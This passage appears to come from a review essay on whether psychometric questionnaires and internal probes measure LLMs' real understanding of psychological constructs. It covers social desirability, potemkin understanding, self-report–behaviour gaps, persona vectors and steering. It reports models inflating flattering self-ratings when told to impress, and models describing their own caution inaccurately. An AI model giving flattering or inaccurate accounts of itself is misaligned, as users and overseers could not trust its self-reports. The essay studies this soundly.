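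Changing the answer format can deal with social desirability more directly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) paired equally flattering statements about different traits, so that a respondent can't look good just by choosing the nicer one. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as 50 invented people with known trait levels, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. They rated the same 60 statements either one by one or in 30 pairs.

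When models were instructed to impress, their scores on the ordinary rating scale moved in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. The pairs recovered the intended personalities less accurately than the ratings did, which may be partly because they collected 30 answers instead of 60, but correlations with the intended trait levels mostly stayed above 0.50. These results come from models that were told to flatter themselves, and models may do so less without that instruction.

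Matched pairs also help test comprehension. A model that only knows which traits are desirable has no basis for choosing between two equally flattering statements, so it needs more specific knowledge to recover a persona's traits. But the persona descriptions here contained trait words with modifiers such as "extremely" and "a bit", which a model could have matched to the statements. Describing the personas through their jobs and life histories instead would make the test much harder.

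## Defining a construct, recognising it and applying it

A questionnaire tests a construct in one narrow format. Someone who understands extraversion should also be able to define it, tell which of two accounts of a weekend describes the more extraverted person, write a new item that measures it, and notice it in a conversation. Psychologists call applying knowledge from one task to another "transfer". Transfer is a useful test of understanding because a shortcut that works for one task tends to fail on the next. For example, a memorised definition gives little help in comparing the two weekends if neither account uses the textbook's words.

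### When do a few right answers show understanding?

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from a puzzle about exams. Nobody can check every use of a concept, so why does a handful of questions suffice? They treat a concept as a rule that sorts pieces of text into valid and invalid uses. An interpretation of the concept is any function

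$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0, 1\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all relevant texts and 1 means "valid". One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set that language models can have.

Exams work for people, on this view, because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions that no human misunderstanding can get through:

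$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in $S$ correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. Each text it then gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages. In the study's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem by matching "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

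Mancoridis and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. They prove that keystones are valid if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, but this condition is sufficient, not necessary. A model that misunderstood haikus in a way no person does, and also defined them wrongly, would still fail the keystone. A misunderstanding undermines the test only if the model still answers the test questions correctly, and experiments have to show whether models have such misunderstandings.

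### Thirty-two concepts and seven models

The experiment used 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy and catastrophizing. The biases are the closest of these to the constructs in questionnaires. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also classify examples of the concept, generate an example under given constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

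| Task | Published failure rate, all concepts | Answers wrong, all concepts | Answers wrong, psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 28% | 35% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 16% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29% |

The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers. Guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than chance". They didn't double the rates for generating and editing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The figures are easy to misread, and the post itself wrongly halves the generating and editing rates as well as the classification rate.

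The average scores for the biases obscure a difference between writing examples and recognising them. Models were fairly good at writing a scene that showed two given biases and avoided a third, as judged by psychologists. They were much worse at spotting biases in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Unlike the textbook cases a model can write, real posts often leave it unclear whether the poster is catastrophizing or is being treated badly by a boyfriend.

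The labels for these posts are also uncertain. Three psychologists judged each post, and the majority decided. Suppose that each is right 80% of the time and that they err independently. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.90$$

and a perfect model would appear to get 10% wrong. If each psychologist is right only 70% of the time, a perfect model would appear to get 22% wrong. If the models' errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, the observed 35% corresponds to true error rates of about 31% and 24% in the two cases. Label noise probably explains part of the failure but not most of it.

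The tasks also have smaller problems. The psychologists saw a definition and decided whether the post's author showed the bias, while the standard question to the models was whether the text was "a true instance" of the concept. In the editing task, a model sometimes had to add one line of dialogue to a long post full of a bias and make it obvious that the bias was absent, which may be impossible however well the model understands the bias.

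The lack of a human comparison matters more. The LessWrong post notes that students regularly memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and some of the models' failures might resemble human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they chose the examples themselves. The obvious remedy is to give people the same tasks and count the errors made by those who defined the concept correctly.

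Passing a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, only modestly raised the chance that a model would then answer all ten further questions correctly. But ten out of ten is a harsh standard. A respondent with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would meet it only 35% of the time.

### Do models agree with their own examples?

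A model that fails to apply a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it or no consistent idea at all, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish the two. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judge in a new conversation whether each of their own texts was an example. The incoherence score is the rate at which a model's judgements disagreed with its original labels, doubled as before. It averaged 0.22, so models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, and in only 6% of cases for psychological biases.

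Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on 22% of its texts about biases, although the psychologists had accepted everything it wrote in the generation task. The contradictions may therefore come more from how it judges texts than from how it writes them. This fits poorly with the framework, which gives each model a single interpretation $f$, because a model that writes by one standard and judges by another has at least two.

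All these models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the tasks on psychological biases with models from 2026. However, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a broader set of self-agreement tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 491 concepts came mostly from general-knowledge, medical and financial benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. The mean of the two is 0.78, which corresponds to an incoherence score of 0.22, the same as the 2025 figure.

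That is weak evidence of no progress, because the concepts and prompts were different. GPT-4o was the least coherent of the nine models in 2025, yet it came close to perfect agreement on several comparable tests in the newer study. How well a model agrees with itself apparently depends heavily on what it is asked about. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that a tendency to say yes, the same response bias that distorts questionnaires, could raise agreement.

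Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the consistency of ten models with how often each repeated medical errors that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after controlling for scores on a medical exam (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict errors on that concept, so the pattern holds only across models and may reflect other differences between them. It is still a good reason not to treat coherent use of a construct as correct use.

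### Knowing a concept and failing to use it

In people, the abilities to do something, explain it and spot mistakes in it usually come together. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that separate mechanisms may support each ability in a language model, so they think "potemkin" is the wrong description. GPT-4o could use the rule about rhymes to explain and to check, but the rule didn't control what it wrote. Nobody can tell from its behaviour whether the mechanism it needed for writing was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by something else.

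If they are right, success or failure on one task is weaker evidence about whether a model understands a construct than it would be for a person. If a model defined agreeableness correctly, we would learn little about whether it could recognise an agreeable person.

An experiment on theory of mind illustrates how much of a failure to apply knowledge may be recoverable. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small open models on short stories. Llama 3.1 8B identified what a character knew or believed in 99.4% of cases but predicted the character's behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong one. Accuracy rose to 63.2% when the prompt included a reminder of the character's mental state, and further, to 69.7%, after brief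 additional training on a related question with its answer.

So the model could use the information once something drew attention to it. But a reminder also leaves the model less to work out for itself, and Saxena and colleagues avoid concluding that it had all the required knowledge from the start. Help with one task could also reduce accuracy on another. Solved examples raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. A respondent with a general grasp of how beliefs guide action shouldn't improve on one task and get worse on the other.

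### Explaining constructs, spotting them in text and writing items

*Cognitive Representation in Large Language Models* applies three such tasks to psychological constructs. Experts rated the models' explanations of constructs 4.33 out of 5 on average. When models estimated people's psychological attributes from text, the estimates correlated 0.58 with measured personality traits, 0.52 with depression and 0.26 with anxiety. The questionnaires the models wrote also showed convergent validity with established measures.

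The contrast between good explanations and poor estimates of anxiety resembles the potemkin results, but it may instead arise because people's texts reveal little about how anxious they are. Whether 0.26 is a bad result depends on how well a clinician would do with the same texts.

A good explanation is fairly easy to produce from memory, so a harder test is whether a model notices when a definition is wrong. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested this with technical terms and found 69 falsified definitions that every tested model accepted. One definition said that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs but left out where the failure has to be. The study suggests that models with broad knowledge fill in the missing part and overlook the omission. They fail to read closely, but to make this mistake they must know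 what the full definition should contain. A psychological version of the test might define the sunk cost fallacy as continuing with a failing project, without mentioning past investments.

Social scientists now use language models to label constructs in interviews and online comments. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that agreement with human labels shows reliability, not validity. One of Pita's examples is Matz and colleagues' study of speed dates. ChatGPT's ratings of romantic attraction correlated 0.21 to 0.35 with those of human raters, but only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. The model and the human raters agreed because both mistakenly took negative wording as a sign of rejection.

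Changing the wording of a prompt can switch a model from missing a concept to applying it too often. Pita describes several tests on "authority", one of the moral concerns in a well-known theory of morality. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each moral concern separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as authority. When they asked about all the concerns at once, it applied the label far too often. Its labels for "care", another of the concerns, stayed stable under the same changes. People also found authority harder than care, but the best human annotator still scored an F1 of 0.67 on authority, compared with 0.25 for the best model. These results suggest that the models tested lack a firm grasp of authority.

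Pita proposes splitting a construct into components and testing each one separately. For care, the text has to present someone as suffering, the author has to treat the suffering as morally relevant and take a stance on it, and the case has to be distinct from fairness or loyalty. The model must quote evidence for each component, and a fixed rule combines the answers. Testing the components separately would show where a wrong label came from. It can't fully exclude shortcuts, because a model could use a shortcut to judge each component and then find a quotation to match.

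Items written by a model have to work on people, but convergent validity alone is weak evidence that the model understands the construct. A model with little understanding can lightly reword "Am the life of the party" and produce an item that correlates well with established extraversion scales. Better evidence would come from items that differ clearly from the published ones and are nearly unrelated to other traits. Items that are merely flattering would probably fail the second condition. The strongest test would use a newly defined construct, for which no items exist to reword.

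### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

In all these tasks, the researcher tells the model which construct to use. Other studies compare what models say about themselves or their attitudes with what they do when nobody mentions the construct. Song and colleagues made such a comparison using reply probabilities, but their measure of behaviour had several weaknesses. Two further studies used text that the models wrote.

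*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values and paired each with an everyday task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in whether they said they were white or Black. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o scored whether the advice favoured values such as care or respect for authority.

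The questionnaire scores correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, benevolent sexism 0.43 with respect for authority, and hostile sexism −0.37 with fairness. With only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to differ reliably from zero, so these results are suggestive at best. The scores did not predict behaviour on the everyday tasks, where the correlations were at best weakly positive, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but wrote letters praising a woman's "warm and generous spirit".

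The negative correlations may partly reflect model size. In the housing task, larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones from the same family, while scoring lower on the racism questionnaire. A larger model probably recognises racist items more reliably and rejects them. It may also have more information about which groups live in which neighbourhoods, which it can use to discriminate. If so, better comprehension of the items would contribute to the gap between questionnaire scores and bias in the task.

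Questionnaires on racism and sexism were written for people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour could come from the questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* addresses this by using five factors derived from items about how models behave. Each of the 25 models replied five times to 20 ordinary user requests, which gave 2,500 replies. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the replies.

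| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Guardedness, or caution about risky requests, is the most informative row. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect self-description could have correlated about 0.79 with them. The actual correlation was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.16. Ratings by people and by model judges both showed stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' self-descriptions didn't reflect them.

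Verbosity is a partial exception, though self-described verbosity was nearly unrelated to the number of words a model wrote (correlation 0.12). With only 25 models, even a correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance, and the study estimates that confirming one that size would take about 50 models.

For responsiveness, self-descriptions agreed much better with the model judges than with people, so a researcher who had used only model judges would have declared that part of the questionnaire valid. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests), but it fits Pita's point that agreement can come from a shared bias.

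### What does a gap between answers and behaviour show?

A hypothetical model scores 4.6 out of 5 on an agreeableness questionnaire. It also rates the agreeableness of the writers of 200 messages, and its ratings correlate 0.60 with those of people who know the writers. But in ordinary conversation it is curt and quick to find fault, and people rate its replies 2.2 out of 5 for agreeableness.

The gap between 4.6 and 2.2 is a strong reason not to use the questionnaire to predict how this model will treat users. It also weakens the claim that the model has an agreeable disposition, at least in conversation. It is only weak evidence against comprehension, because the model's ratings of other people are decent evidence that it can recognise agreeableness, and a developer may have instructed it to keep its replies short and critical.

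The high self-rating still needs an explanation. The model may be giving the flattering answer, repeating how developers describe their assistants, or applying a different standard of agreeableness to itself. A few further tests would narrow this down:

| Test | Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to answer the same users warmly | It does | It can apply the construct but doesn't by default |
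| | It remains curt | It can't turn what it recognises into writing |
| Have it rate its own replies, without saying whose they are | Low ratings | It recognises its own bluntness, so its self-description is at fault |
| | High ratings | It has an odd standard, or it favours its own style |
| Have it fill in the questionnaire for the author of those replies | Low score | It can get from behaviour to the items |
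| | High score | It doesn't connect the items with this kind of behaviour |

When a model is asked for a warm reply, the reply tests comprehension because the model has to use the construct. Without that request, its replies mainly show what it tends to do. The potemkin tasks and the reference letters differ in the same way. If a model is asked for an example of catastrophizing and fails to write one, it has failed to apply the concept, even if the reason is unclear. But a model that calls a woman "warm" in a reference letter hasn't failed to do anything it was asked to do, and it may be able to explain why the word is a stereotype.

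The study of 25 models contains a real case close to the invented one. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average. It was one of the three judges whose combined ratings of guardedness correlated 0.63 with people's. The published figure is for all three judges together, so Opus may have contributed less than the others, but its mistaken self-description is no reason to think that it can't recognise guardedness in another model's replies.

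Good ratings of others also need checking, because a judge can agree with people by relying on a cue that often accompanies the trait. The panel's verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count. The correlation for people's ratings was 0.44, apparently because they paid more attention to whether the extra words were wanted. In the invented case, the model's ratings of the 200 writers might reflect little more than politeness or a general impression of niceness. To rule this out, some of the messages should come from people who are polite but uncooperative, or rude but generous. If the model still agreed with people who know the writers, it would have to be using something closer to agreeableness itself.

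## Evidence from inside the model

A test based only on answers cannot distinguish two systems that give the same answers for different reasons. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates the problem with small neural networks that draw a skull. In one network, the internal calculations reflect the skull's symmetry. Networks trained on the picture by the standard method usually draw its two sides through separate pathways, as altering their internal numbers shows. Similarly, a language model could answer items about parties and talkativeness using one concept of sociability, or using separate learned patterns that happen to give consistent answers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that models' internal successes may be real, but argues that these successes often don't rest on a small set of general rules.

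A language model represents each word or word fragment it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, which it updates in dozens of successive layers. Researchers call these numbers activations. They can read, compare and change them, which gives three kinds of evidence:

- **Decoding:** a simple statistical model, called a probe, predicts something from the activations, such as how lonely a described person is. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.
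- **Geometry:** researchers find a direction in the space of activations for each construct and check whether related constructs have similar directions. Success shows that the model organises the constructs roughly as people's answers do.
- **Steering:** researchers add a direction to the activations while the model is working and see whether its answers change. Success shows that the direction can affect the answers, but not that the model normally relies on it.

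### From one questionnaire to six others

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for all three kinds of evidence in one study. Their human data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who answered 114 items in Traditional Chinese. The items belong to seven scales covering empathy, positive and negative feelings, peace of mind, the Big Five, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. The scales divide into 16 subscales, giving 120 correlations between subscales to reproduce.

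The researchers tested 14 models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each of the seven sizes came as a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, also trained to follow instructions. The prompt contained a student's answers to one of seven scales, and the model answered the items of the other six as that student, one item at a time. The researchers repeated this with each scale in the prompt.

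Larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations better but exaggerated it more. Among nine variants the team examined closely, the slope relating model correlations to human ones rose from 0.52 in the smallest to 1.53 in Qwen 14B Instruct. If models only filter out noise, as Liu and colleagues proposed, correcting the human correlations for measurement error should bring the slope down to about 1. After this correction, the slope was still between 1.19 and 1.39 in the variants with at least 7 billion parameters.

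This figure is weaker evidence against noise filtering than it looks. It comes from the total scores of the seven scales, some of which, such as the total across all ten Big Five items, have no clear meaning. With the 16 subscales, the corrected slopes were only 0.62 to 0.92. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to very short Big Five subscales, whose low alphas make the correction too strong. But with only the nine subscales that had an alpha of at least 0.70, the slopes were still 0.80 to 1.05. The slopes exceeded 1 in every large variant only when the analysis was limited to the five most reliable subscales, which leaves ten correlations.

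### How to find a direction for a construct

To find a direction for loneliness, Hsu and colleagues wrote prompts that contained an invented person's answers to all 114 items. In the "high" condition, they set the loneliness items to the maximum, and in the "low" condition to the minimum. All the other answers were random. The model then continued the text after open questions, such as how the person spends a weekend or maintains a friendship, and the researchers averaged the activations over the words it wrote. With 20 questions and 10 sets of random answers, each condition had 200 pieces of text. The direction for subscale $k$ is the difference between the two averages:

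$$\mathbf{d}_k = \frac{1}{200}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{high}} \mathbf{a}_i - \sum_{j \in \text{low}} \mathbf{a}_j\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the average activation over text $i$. Random answers to the other items should largely cancel out, so the remaining difference should reflect loneliness. The method adapts persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and change a model's character traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes persona vectors for the Big Five the same way, subtracting a model's average activations under a low-trait prompt from those under a high-trait prompt.

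The next step is to compare the directions with the human data. The Mantel test correlates the 120 cosines between pairs of directions with the 120 human correlations:

$$r_M = \text{corr}_{\,i<j}\left(\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j),\ r_{ij}^{\text{human}}\right)$$

An ordinary significance test would treat the 120 pairs as independent, but each subscale appears in 15 of them, so one badly estimated direction would affect 15 cosines. The Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the subscale names in one of the two tables, which moves all 15 values for a subscale together, and then recomputing the correlation. Hsu and colleagues did this 10,000 times and counted how often the correlation after shuffling was at least as high as the original.

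The table below shows the results for six of the variants. The last two columns give the amplification slope in the model's answers and the slope that a probe recovers from its activations:

| Variant | Geometry ($r_M$) | Slope in answers | Slope from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 0.42 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
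| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.38 |

Only the larger instruct models had directions whose arrangement clearly resembled the human data. None of the seven base models had a match above 0.14. The researchers chose the layer for each variant after seeing which one gave the best match, and this favours high values. At a fixed depth of about 60% of the layers, the match fell from 0.66 to 0.51 in Qwen 14B Instruct and from 0.42 to 0.29 in Qwen 7B Instruct, but didn't change in Llama 8B Instruct. So the choice of layer explains some of the result, but not most of it.

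### What else could produce this geometry?

Similar wording in the questionnaires probably doesn't explain the match. Hsu and colleagues measured the similarity of the item texts with two kinds of embeddings and controlled for it statistically. The average match across all 14 variants fell only from 0.115 to 0.113. That average isn't very informative, since most variants had a weak match to begin with, but the match fell by less than 0.03 in every variant. These controls are limited because embeddings capture topic better than opposite meanings.

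The wording of the model's replies is a more serious concern. Someone with high life satisfaction and someone with many positive feelings would both describe their weekend in cheerful words. The researchers averaged the activations over these descriptions, so the two directions could be similar because the texts are similar. Addressing this would require controlling for the similarity of the generated texts, since controlling for the similarity of the questionnaire items doesn't. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) makes the related point that directions computed from contrasting texts can retain those texts' patterns of vocabulary and syntax.

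The directions could also match the human correlations partly because they reflect how pleasant each subscale is. Many of the subscales concern well-being, so a model that arranged them only by pleasantness would get many relations right. The halo baseline that Milano and Marocco used for questionnaire answers would also work here. It would assign +1 to pleasant subscales and −1 to unpleasant ones, then multiply the two values for each pair. To show that the model captures more than pleasantness, the directions would have to match the human correlations better than these products do.

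Hsu and colleagues also don't say whether they flipped the reverse-keyed items when they set a subscale's items to the maximum. Their questionnaire has one regular and one reverse-keyed item for each Big Five trait. If they didn't flip the reverse-keyed items, the person in the "high" condition for extraversion would strongly agree with both an extraverted and an introverted statement. This mistake would probably weaken the match rather than create it, and the published code should show whether it happened.

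### Do base models lack the structure?

Qwen 14B Base exaggerates human correlations in its answers, with a slope of 1.28, although its internal directions barely resemble the human pattern. A model can therefore exaggerate these correlations without having directions that closely match the human pattern. Across all 14 variants, the closeness of this match correlates 0.68 with the slope, but among the base models the correlation is only 0.17. Variants from the same family also share much of their training, so the 14 variants are not independent cases.

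Two other studies suggest that base models already have some organised idea of these constructs before instruction tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) from about 200 short scenarios each. It then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a concern scored higher along that concern's direction. In all 35 combinations of concern and base model, the labelled posts scored higher than a baseline of merely conventional social norms. The difference was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer.

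Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Geometry* that base models match Schwartz's circle of values more closely than instruct models do. They computed directions for 20 values and compared the cosines between them with the circle, on which neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart. With a difference-of-averages method like Hsu's, the match was 0.46 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.24 in the instruct version. Their best method gave 0.51 and 0.33.

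The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the models had different tasks. Yu's and Abootorabi's teams gave the models finished texts to read, while Hsu's team made them write. A base model that receives 114 answers and an open question may not continue as the described person, and if its replies in the high and low conditions hardly differ, the direction is mostly noise. This explanation remains a guess because the studies also differ in constructs, models and language, but it would be easy to test by recomputing Hsu's directions for the base models from the texts that the instruct models wrote.

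Failing to find a direction is generally weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The information may sit in a layer nobody checked, or the model may encode it in a way that no single direction captures. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the directions in their small models are unreliable, so even a real match could score near zero.

### A probe can learn the relation by itself

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether the activations contain information about constructs that the prompt doesn't mention. They recorded the activations just before the model answered an item and trained a regression on them to predict the student's own response. In Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of 96 predictions of one subscale from the answers to another scale were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.29 between predicted and actual scores.

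When the researchers shuffled the activations among students, the slope in this model fell from 1.70 to 0.25. The probe therefore depends on information about the particular student. But this doesn't show that the model has connected the constructs. Suppose that the activations $\mathbf{h}$ contain only a copy of the student's answers $\mathbf{x}$ to the source scale, so that $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}$, and that no answer gets lost. If a regression on the answers themselves would predict loneliness as $\boldsymbol\beta^\top\mathbf{x}$, then there are weights $\mathbf{w}$ for the activations with

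$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} = \boldsymbol\beta^\top\mathbf{x}$$

and the probe can predict loneliness just as well. In this case the relation between the answers and loneliness comes from the human data used to train the probe, and the model has merely remembered the prompt.

The results for small models fit this explanation. Qwen 0.5B Instruct's answers had a slope of only 0.52, but a probe on its activations had a slope of 1.47, and the resulting correlations matched the human pattern at 0.73. Either a very small model has a good grasp of these constructs and can't express it, or the pattern comes from the probe's training. Training the same regression directly on the students' answers, without a language model, would help distinguish these possibilities. Only what the activations add to that regression's predictions could count as evidence about the model.

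Hsu and colleagues also showed that their analysis can inflate the probe's slopes. They generated artificial activations from scores with exactly the human correlations, added noise, and ran the same analysis. A correct method would return a slope of 1, but theirs returned 1.03 to 1.11 with the least noise and 1.39 to 1.56 with the most. Much of the range found in real models (1.38 to 1.77) could therefore come from the method.

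Subtracting an estimated baseline for each model left values between −0.09 and 0.66. Across nine models, these adjusted values still correlated 0.88 with the slopes in the answers. The correction is rough, however, because the noise estimate behind the baseline came from the contrastive directions and not from the probe. In a conference abstract on the same study, Hsu and colleagues concluded that differences in output mainly reflect how models read out their internal representations. The full paper doesn't draw this conclusion and states that the results don't identify a causal path from the directions to the answers.

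### Meaning without the telltale words

If an internal representation of sadness responds only to words such as "devastated", it is detecting words rather than the emotion. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested for this with 96 short scenes, each evoking one of eight emotions without naming any. One scene about grief describes a table set for two, an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. Each emotion appeared in three different settings, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

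In all six models, probes identified the emotion almost perfectly in ordinary texts with emotion words. On the scenes without emotion words, they scored 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained only on texts with emotion words still scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes. The larger models did better, which suggests that their representations depend less on particular words.

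This rules out matching against a simple list of emotion words, but the models could still rely on broader word associations. For example, urns appear in a lot of writing about death. Keeman checked the scenes with a keyword-based program, and a stricter baseline would train the same probes on ordinary embeddings of the scenes. Although emotion was easy to decode, the activations in four of the six models clustered more by type of text than by emotion.

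Keeman also copied activations from one text into the model's processing of another, a technique called patching. Patches from a text about a different emotion succeeded in all 17 cases, and Keeman concludes that they carry a general signal that something emotional is happening. But Keeman defines success as a shift toward the emotion of the source text, so a successful patch from a text about rage would push the answer toward rage. That would indicate a signal specific to rage. The conclusion follows only if success meant that the model correctly named the emotion in the receiving text.

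In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared messages with almost identical wording. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their own company, Anthropic, and used stories the model had written to compute directions in its activations for 171 emotions. In one test message, a user feels great because a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has removed all their pain. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, activation along the "terrified" direction rose. The rise appeared only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. Matching on emotional vocabulary can't explain the rise, because the message's wording was cheerful.

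Researchers also tested negation, which matters for reversed items. In early layers, the direction for an emotion responded similarly to a user who felt the emotion and one who said they didn't. By the late layers, it barely responded to the negated version. Ordinary embeddings tend to miss this distinction. If a model's late layers handle "Don't talk a lot" the same way, the model may have processed the negation correctly even if it answers reversed items badly.

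The overall arrangement of the emotions is less informative. The two main dimensions among the 171 directions correlated with human ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and how intense (0.66) the emotions are. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also reports that emotion directions form a circle like the one psychologists use for human feelings. But Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised by their result and expect that a simple embedding of the emotion words might give a similar map.

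Two other studies tested whether a direction works outside the material it came from. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, value directions computed from English conversations also changed a model's answers to values questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, which English vocabulary alone can't easily explain. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain each answer. They computed directions that predict the characters' trait scores, and these directions also separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait.

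The directions in that study show that what the model uses to describe a character is related to how it represents trait words, as one would expect if it had a general concept of the trait. They can't show whether the model is right about Tony Soprano, because the trait scores came from the model itself.

### What steering can show

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to its activations:

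$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the push stronger, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it. If a model relates loneliness to life satisfaction, adding the loneliness direction should lower its life satisfaction scores as well as raise its loneliness scores.

Hsu and colleagues tried this for all pairs of their 16 subscales and regard the results as exploratory. In Llama 8B Instruct, after they removed general tendencies such as a direction raising every answer, the pattern of changes correlated 0.28 with the human correlations (p = 0.009). But they had computed these directions by regression on the students' real scores. If two subscales correlate in people, the regression tends to produce similar directions for them, which have similar effects, so some of the match results from the method itself. With the contrastive directions, which don't use the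 students' scores, the correlation was 0.14 and could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

Yu and colleagues have stronger results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, answers to a morality questionnaire rose or fell almost in proportion to the strength of steering. Steering toward loyalty, authority and sanctity also made answers about political views more conservative, in line with research on people, and shifted answers about Schwartz's values in theoretically expected ways. The scoring of the values questionnaire corrected for each model's general tendency to give high ratings, so an increase in agreement can't explain that shift, though a learned association between words about authority and words about conservatism still could.

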